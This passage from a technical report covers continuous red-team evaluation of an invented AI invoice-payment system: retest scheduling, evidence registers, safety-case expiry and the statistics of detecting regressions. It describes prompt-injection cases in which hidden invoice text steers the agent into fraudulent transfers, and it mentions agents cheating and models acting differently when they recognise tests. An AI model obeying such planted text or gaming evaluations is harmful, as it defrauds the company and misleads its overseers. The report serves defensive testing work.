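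For most owners, a combined rule is better than either rule alone, provided that the event tests are cheap. It also lets different parts of a system have different intervals. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested a similar idea on the business data that agents use to answer questions. Its system refreshed fast-changing data every day, slower data every week and the most stable data every 30 days. After 28 days, the agent gave 4 outdated answers in 180 tasks with these refreshes and 45 without them. The study concerned stale facts, not security tests, but the same principle applies to red-team results. The age of the original report is less useful to know than how often a part changes and how long the owner waits to recheck it.

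For the invoice company, a reasonable starting point would be:

- Compare the live tool definitions with stored copies every day, which costs almost nothing.
- After each announced change, replay the regression suite and search for new attacks on the parts affected.
- Run a full test after a major change, such as a new model or a new route between agents.
- Run a full test about every seven weeks in any case, on dates that the tool operators can't predict.
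- Start a new discovery test when a much stronger attacking model or a relevant new technique appears.

The seven-week interval depends on the example's invented costs and the assumption that the company hears about three-quarters of harmful changes. The company can correct both as results come in. At the assumed rate, the event tests should miss about two harmful changes a year. If the calendar tests find five in the first year, and replays on the old configuration confirm that they are new, the rate is probably higher than assumed and the interval should be shorter. Finding none in a year would be weaker evidence for a longer interval, because the calendar tests may have missed some.

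## What a continuous-evaluation pipeline must record and rerun

Even with a good schedule, the invoice company has to decide after each change which old results it can still use. For this it needs a record that connects each claim to its evidence, and the evidence to the parts of the system it depends on. There is little research to draw on. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by main subject and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on how evidence holds up over time. Most of the methods below are proposals that nobody has tried on a working system.

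### An evidence register

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes an Evidence Validity Register with one record for each piece of evidence that an owner relies on. An invented record for the repaired white-text attack might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | White text in an invoice causes a fraudulent payment in at most 1 percent of attempts |
| Evidence | 400 attempts after the repair, none successful, with full logs |
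| Uncertainty | 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.9 percent |
| Configuration | The exact models, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and controls tested |
| Conditions | PDF invoices from suppliers not on the approved list |
| Date and owner | 1 September, head of payments |
| Review date and expiry | 1 October and 1 December |
| Dependencies | Account check and transfer tool (critical), model (critical), document server (relevant) |
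| Events that require reassessment | A new release of either tool server, or any change to the account check |
| Decision that relies on it | The payment agent may send up to €10,000 |

The owner has to set the 1 percent limit before the test, and the claim counts as supported only if the top of the interval is at or below that limit. With 25 clean attempts, the interval would reach 13.7 percent, so the claim would be unresolved. Srivastava's rules don't allow full deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

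When something changes, the response depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence depends on the changed part. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| Size of change | If the changed part is peripheral to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Minor | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Major | Review | Retest | Invalid |

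In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the owner can't use the evidence for new decisions until someone reruns the test, but an existing permission can stand until a set deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the claim becomes unresolved at once, and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider the authorisation.

Srivastava gives the example of an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. A major model change invalidates one of its four records, sends one for retesting and one for review, and doesn't affect the fourth. A small edit to the agent's prompt affects none of them. The register doesn't add up small edits, so fifty in a row could rewrite the prompt without triggering a test. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each owner to set a limit on accumulated changes.

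### Expiry dates and lists of changes

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, take a stricter approach. A Profile is a signed statement that one agent works reliably within stated limits. It has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner, such as a new kind of high-risk action, the removal of an important control, or a new path by which one agent can delegate to another. The two example Profiles, one for a coding agent and one for an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, are each valid for at most one month. Hsu and colleagues also mention that every Profile could be revoked after a fixed number of days unless someone validates it again.

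Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can have time limits too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. The main claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

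Going three months without testing would be risky, so any change to the model, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions requires a new validation. Until the agent passes, it can propose code but can't merge it into the product. This is also a good compromise for the invoice company, because its agent is still useful if it only prepares payments for a person to approve.

Barrett also led a review of a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why.

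DeepMind's answer was a safety margin: if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers object that DeepMind is working to increase some of the abilities in question, such as a model's awareness of its situation, because these also make products more useful. They say the safety case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

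Aviation has much more experience with this problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises the rules in DO-330, a standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft software. A tool keeps its approval if the tool, its requirements and its environment are all unchanged. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, it needs a new approval, but an analysis of the change can limit how much work has to be repeated.

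Under the aviation standard DO-330, an approval lapses after a change unless the applicant can show that it still applies. In Srivastava's register, evidence normally stays valid unless someone has listed a dependency on the changed part. The aviation default seems safer for AI agents, because their dependencies are hard to list. The rest of the aviation system transfers less well because, as Zietsman notes, the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, assumes that the same input always gives the same output.

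| Method | Time limit | What ends it sooner | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Validity Register | Set for each record | A change to a listed dependency | No, only an invented example and a demonstration script |
| Agent Reliability Profiles | One month in the examples | A change on the list | No, a working draft from September 2026 |
| Robot maker's safety case | Three months | Failure to pass validation after an update | No, the company is fictional and most of the evidence doesn't exist yet |
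| Review of DeepMind's safety case | None proposed | Behaviour that the developer should name in advance | The review took place, but the advice on duration is a recommendation |
| DO-330 | None in Zietsman's summary | A change, unless the applicant shows it doesn't matter | Yes, in aircraft certification |

None of this establishes that one month or three months is the right limit for an AI agent. The time limits are best treated as a backstop for changes nobody noticed, with their length calculated from the inspection formula.

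### The pipeline step by step

These ideas can be combined into a procedure that runs whenever the system changes.

1. **Fingerprint the configuration.** Calculate a separate hash for each model setting, prompt, live tool definition, permission, memory snapshot, protocol version and connection. One hash for the whole system would reveal a change but not its location. Record the attacking model, the judge and the scoring rule too, because changing any of them can change the results.
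2. **Detect a difference.** Compare the current fingerprint with the one attached to the last accepted results. To catch changes that a hash can't, send a fixed set of requests to the models and tools and compare the answers with earlier ones.
3. **Find the dependent claims.** Look up every claim whose evidence depends on the changed part.
4. **Select tests.** Include the tests behind those claims, new tests that target the change itself, and a random sample of the remaining tests.
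5. **Repeat them enough times.** Choose the number of runs from the smallest rise in attack success that would matter, before seeing any results.
6. **Search for new attacks.** Set aside a separate budget for discovery, because regression runs can absorb any amount of money. Judge this search by the distinct techniques it tries and not by its number of attempts.
7. **Update the record.** Store the results with the new fingerprint, add any successful attack to the regression suite, and count tests that failed to run separately from attacks that the system blocked.
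8. **Release, restrict or roll back.** If a claim is unresolved, limit the agents to actions that don't depend on it, or return to the last configuration that passed.

The first two steps are harder when someone else owns the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume that the tested configuration stays the same. The paper proposes software that updates a safety case after every round of testing, a second tool that outside assessors use to check it, and a registry of approved versions. The registry would let an auditor see which version of the safety case applied on the day of an incident.

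The logs have to include more than the final outcome. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 red-teaming studies that had released code, data or other materials, and found that differing measures and incomplete records of what the agents did made the results hard to compare or reproduce. For the invoice system, a useful log would include the messages between agents, the contents of memory, the text each tool returned and any payment that a control blocked. The company has to save these at the time. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) warns that organisations often discover which data they needed only after the chance to collect it has gone.

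### Two changes to the invoice system

The table shows how the pipeline handles two of the earlier changes. In the first, the payments firm makes the account number optional. In the second, the company lets the reader send urgent invoices straight to the payment agent.

| Step | Tool description rewritten | Delegation path added |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | New hash for the transfer tool | New entry in the list of connections |
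| Claims in doubt | White text no longer works; no transfer goes to an unlisted account; the 30 other techniques fail | The planner matches every payment to an order; white text no longer works; the 30 other techniques fail |
| Old tests | The white-text invoice and all 30 techniques | The same tests, with each invoice also marked "urgent" |
| New test | Hidden text tells the agent to leave the account number blank | An approved supplier bills for goods that nobody ordered and marks the invoice "urgent" |
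| What it could reveal | The server pays the account printed on the invoice | The agent pays without a purchase order |
| Decision | Return to the old release, or reject transfers with no account number | Close the path, or require a person's approval for urgent payments |

In each case, someone has to work out what an attacker could do with the difference and write the new test. A language model could draft many such tests for little money. The hash shows only that the description changed, so the pipeline should save the full text of both versions.

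The company can return to the old transfer tool only if the payments firm still offers it. If not, the company could reject every transfer request without an account number. This rule needs its own tests, including a check that ordinary invoices still get paid. For this reason, Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim.

The delegation path is easier to miss. Srivastava's kinds of component include prompts, tools, permissions and workflow, but have no separate entry for connections between agents, so the company would probably record the path as a workflow change. Evidence that lists the model and the tools but not the workflow would then still count as valid. Evidence with no listed dependencies would be safer, because the register sends it for retesting after any change larger than a patch. Under the approach of Hsu and colleagues, a new delegation path would normally void the whole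 Profile. Replacing it takes a lot of work, but voiding it is right here because the payment agent now acts on requests that the planner hasn't checked.

The register also can't flag claims that nobody wrote down. Before the change, every invoice went through the planner because there was no other route to the payment agent. The company might never have recorded "the planner matches every payment to an order" as a claim, since the connections made it true. The company should go through the connection diagram and record what each missing connection prevents.

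### Why it is risky to select tests by dependency

Software developers often save time by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. A test that never runs the changed code should give the same result as before, if nothing else differs. Selecting tests this way works well for ordinary programs because developers can trace which code each test runs.

A language model processes its instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier messages and the document as one text, and any part of that text can affect any action. For example, a new description of the order look-up tool could change how much the planner relies on a note in an invoice, even in runs where the planner never calls the tool. A list of the lines of code that ran can't rule out such an effect.

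A small edit can also have a large effect. One sentence made many more of Vaid's agents cheat, yet an owner using Srivastava's table could easily class a one-sentence edit as a patch. Evidence that lists the prompt only as "relevant" would then need no review.

A more cautious owner would treat all the text an agent reads as a critical dependency for every claim about that agent's choices, and would never class an edit to that text as a patch. Most of the evidence would then need retesting after almost any edit, so the register would save little work.

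Recording a test's dependencies is more useful for controls outside the model. If the payments server rejects transfers above €10,000, a new prompt can't change that. The owner can test the limit by sending requests for larger transfers directly to the server, and needs to repeat the test only when the server or its settings change.

Even there, people can misjudge dependencies. In Srivastava's refund example, one claim is that a server-side check rejects oversized refunds whatever the model does, and the evidence comes from forcing such requests through the check. The example nevertheless lists the model as a critical dependency, so a major model change invalidates the evidence. This dependency is probably unnecessary, but it only causes an extra test, whereas a missing dependency could leave a security hole open until the next full test.

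The best protection against missing dependencies and silent changes is to rerun the whole suite from time to time, whatever the register lists. If a test that the pipeline had skipped now gives a different result, the owner has found one or the other. Between full reruns, the pipeline could run a random tenth of the skipped tests after each change, which would cover any given test about once in ten changes. Neither method finds a missing dependency immediately, and the cost of both depends on how many times each test has to run.

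### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an attack succeeds 2 percent of the time before a change and 5 percent after it. This would be a serious deterioration for a payment agent, but it is hard to detect in a small sample, such as the red team's 25 attempts per technique.

The usual approximation for the number of runs on each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

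Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.05. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives 585, and a slightly more careful formula gives 588, so the owner needs about 590 runs on each version. On average, the attack would succeed about 12 times on the old version and 30 times on the new one.

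The invoice company has 31 known techniques, so a full rerun on the new version alone would take about 18,300 runs. At an invented price of 20 cents a run, this would cost about $3,700, nearly three-quarters of the $5,000 budgeted for a full test in the earlier example. If the company cut the number of runs to 100 per technique, it would spend about $620 and have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2 to roughly 12 percent, but it would usually miss a rise to 5 percent.

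Reusing stored results from the old version would halve the work, but only if the attacker, judge and testing conditions were the same. Alternating some runs between the two versions is safer because of outages like the one in Erdem's study.

Measuring an earlier step in the attack takes fewer runs. In Srivastava's refund example, hidden notes led the agent to request an oversized refund in 3 of 20 cases, although a server-side check added later blocked all 60 forced requests. If the invoice company records every attempted transfer, including those a control stops, it can measure a more frequent event. About 80 runs per version are enough to detect a rise in attempts from 20 to 40 percent. Such a rise would show that the agent had become easier to fool, even if the control still prevented any loss.

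A comparison that finds no significant rise doesn't show that the new version is safe enough. If 12 of 590 attacks succeed, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5 percent. That would support claiming a rate below 4 percent, but not one below 3 percent.

### False alarms

Each comparison at the 5 percent level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. If a suite has 200 tests and a change affects none of them, about ten will still appear to have changed. Some will look like improvements, which could mislead the owner into thinking a vulnerability had disappeared by itself.

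The Bonferroni correction, which Srivastava also uses, divides the permitted error rate among the tests. With 200 tests, each uses a significance level of 0.025 percent instead of 5 percent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the suite below 5 percent. But detecting the rise from 2 to 5 percent then takes about 1,500 runs on each version of the system.

It is usually cheaper to rerun only the tests that raised an alarm, with fresh runs on both versions. Of ten false alarms, about nine or ten will disappear. But a real rise then has to show up twice, so the chance of catching it falls from 80 to 64 percent if both rounds are the same size. The owner can make up for this with a larger second round, since it involves only a few tests.

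Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If the pipeline tests for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points in the planned runs and stops as soon as it finds one, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. With ten checks, it is about 19 percent.

Clinical trials face the same problem, because doctors want to stop early if a treatment is harmful. The simplest correction is to require a significance level of 1 percent at each of the five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method, published in 1979, sets a very strict level at the first look and relaxes it to about 4 percent at the last. It raises the maximum number of runs by only about 3 percent, from 590 to roughly 610. This suits a release test because a disastrous change still shows up early, and a small one gets almost the full sample.

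These corrections apply to the conclusion that a change made the system worse. The company can delay a release before reaching that conclusion, because a few hours' delay does much less harm than a fraudulent payment.

A series of small changes is harder to catch. If each release raises an attack's success rate by half a percentage point, detecting the first increase, from 2.0 to 2.5 percent, would take nearly 14,000 runs on each version. A pipeline that compares each release only with the one before could miss every increase while the rate climbed to 5 percent. It should also compare each release with a fixed older version, such as the last one that passed a full red team. This would also partly fill the gap in Srivastava's register.

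### Comparing results over several years

A fixed suite goes out of date as developers learn to pass it, so the owner needs a second suite that it keeps renewing and scores separately.

Suppose the company's old attack suite succeeds 4 percent of the time against last year's system, and its new suite succeeds 9 percent of the time against this year's. These two numbers don't show whether the system has become less safe. If the new suite also succeeds 9 percent of the time against last year's system, the difference probably comes from the suite. Whenever the suite changes, the owner should run both the old and new suites on the same version of the system.

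A fixed suite is also uninformative once every attack in it fails. The score can't drop below zero, and the system could become much easier to fool before the score rises. Recording attempted transfers as well as completed ones helps with this problem too.

Hsu and colleagues propose that an independent assessor compare agents from different companies by running each one in a shared test environment, with hidden scenarios that change regularly. The assessor would label every result with the version of the hidden set. Comparing results from two versions would be fair only if the assessor ran some agents on both. The shared environment would differ from each company's real one, so a good score there wouldn't replace a test of the company's own system.

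Comparisons over time also rely on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If a newer model is better at recognising tests, its attack success rate could fall even though it is no safer with real invoices. Barrett and colleagues list this as an unresolved objection to the part of their safety case that relies on a model's lack of ability. Hsu and colleagues list it as an open research question.

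An agent may find a regression suite especially easy to recognise, because the suite uses the same invented suppliers and odd invoices every time. The company can change these details between runs and place test invoices among copies of real ones. It could also run some attacks in both a realistic and an obviously artificial setting. If the agent resists much better in the artificial one, the company should distrust the suite's good results. This problem affects controls outside the model less, since a server enforces a payment limit whether or not the agent suspects a test.

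### Standing access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models around the time of a release. OpenAI, for instance, says it has given independent groups early versions of its models before launch since GPT-4. This works for a single release, but the evaluators' knowledge goes out of date as the company changes the model, its tools and its safeguards.

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, updated that review, and promised another if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinion. The argument METR reviewed covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. This limit works like an expiry condition, because a more capable model would need a new argument.

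METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a set period rather than a particular model release. From 16 February to 16 March, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A review like this can include models that a company uses for months before releasing them, or never releases.

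In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

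Standing access could let an evaluator notice a change that the company didn't think worth reporting, and start testing before the next release. How well this works depends on whether evaluators can see the change records and run tests themselves. Publication delays matter more for a system that changes every week, because the tested version may no longer be in use when the report appears.

These arrangements cover the developers' models and internal systems but not a customer's prompts, tools and delegation rules, so the invoice company would still need its own tests. It could give its red team similar access, with a live feed of configuration changes and a working copy of the system to attack. The team could then start testing on the day a supplier rewrites a tool, without waiting for a new contract.
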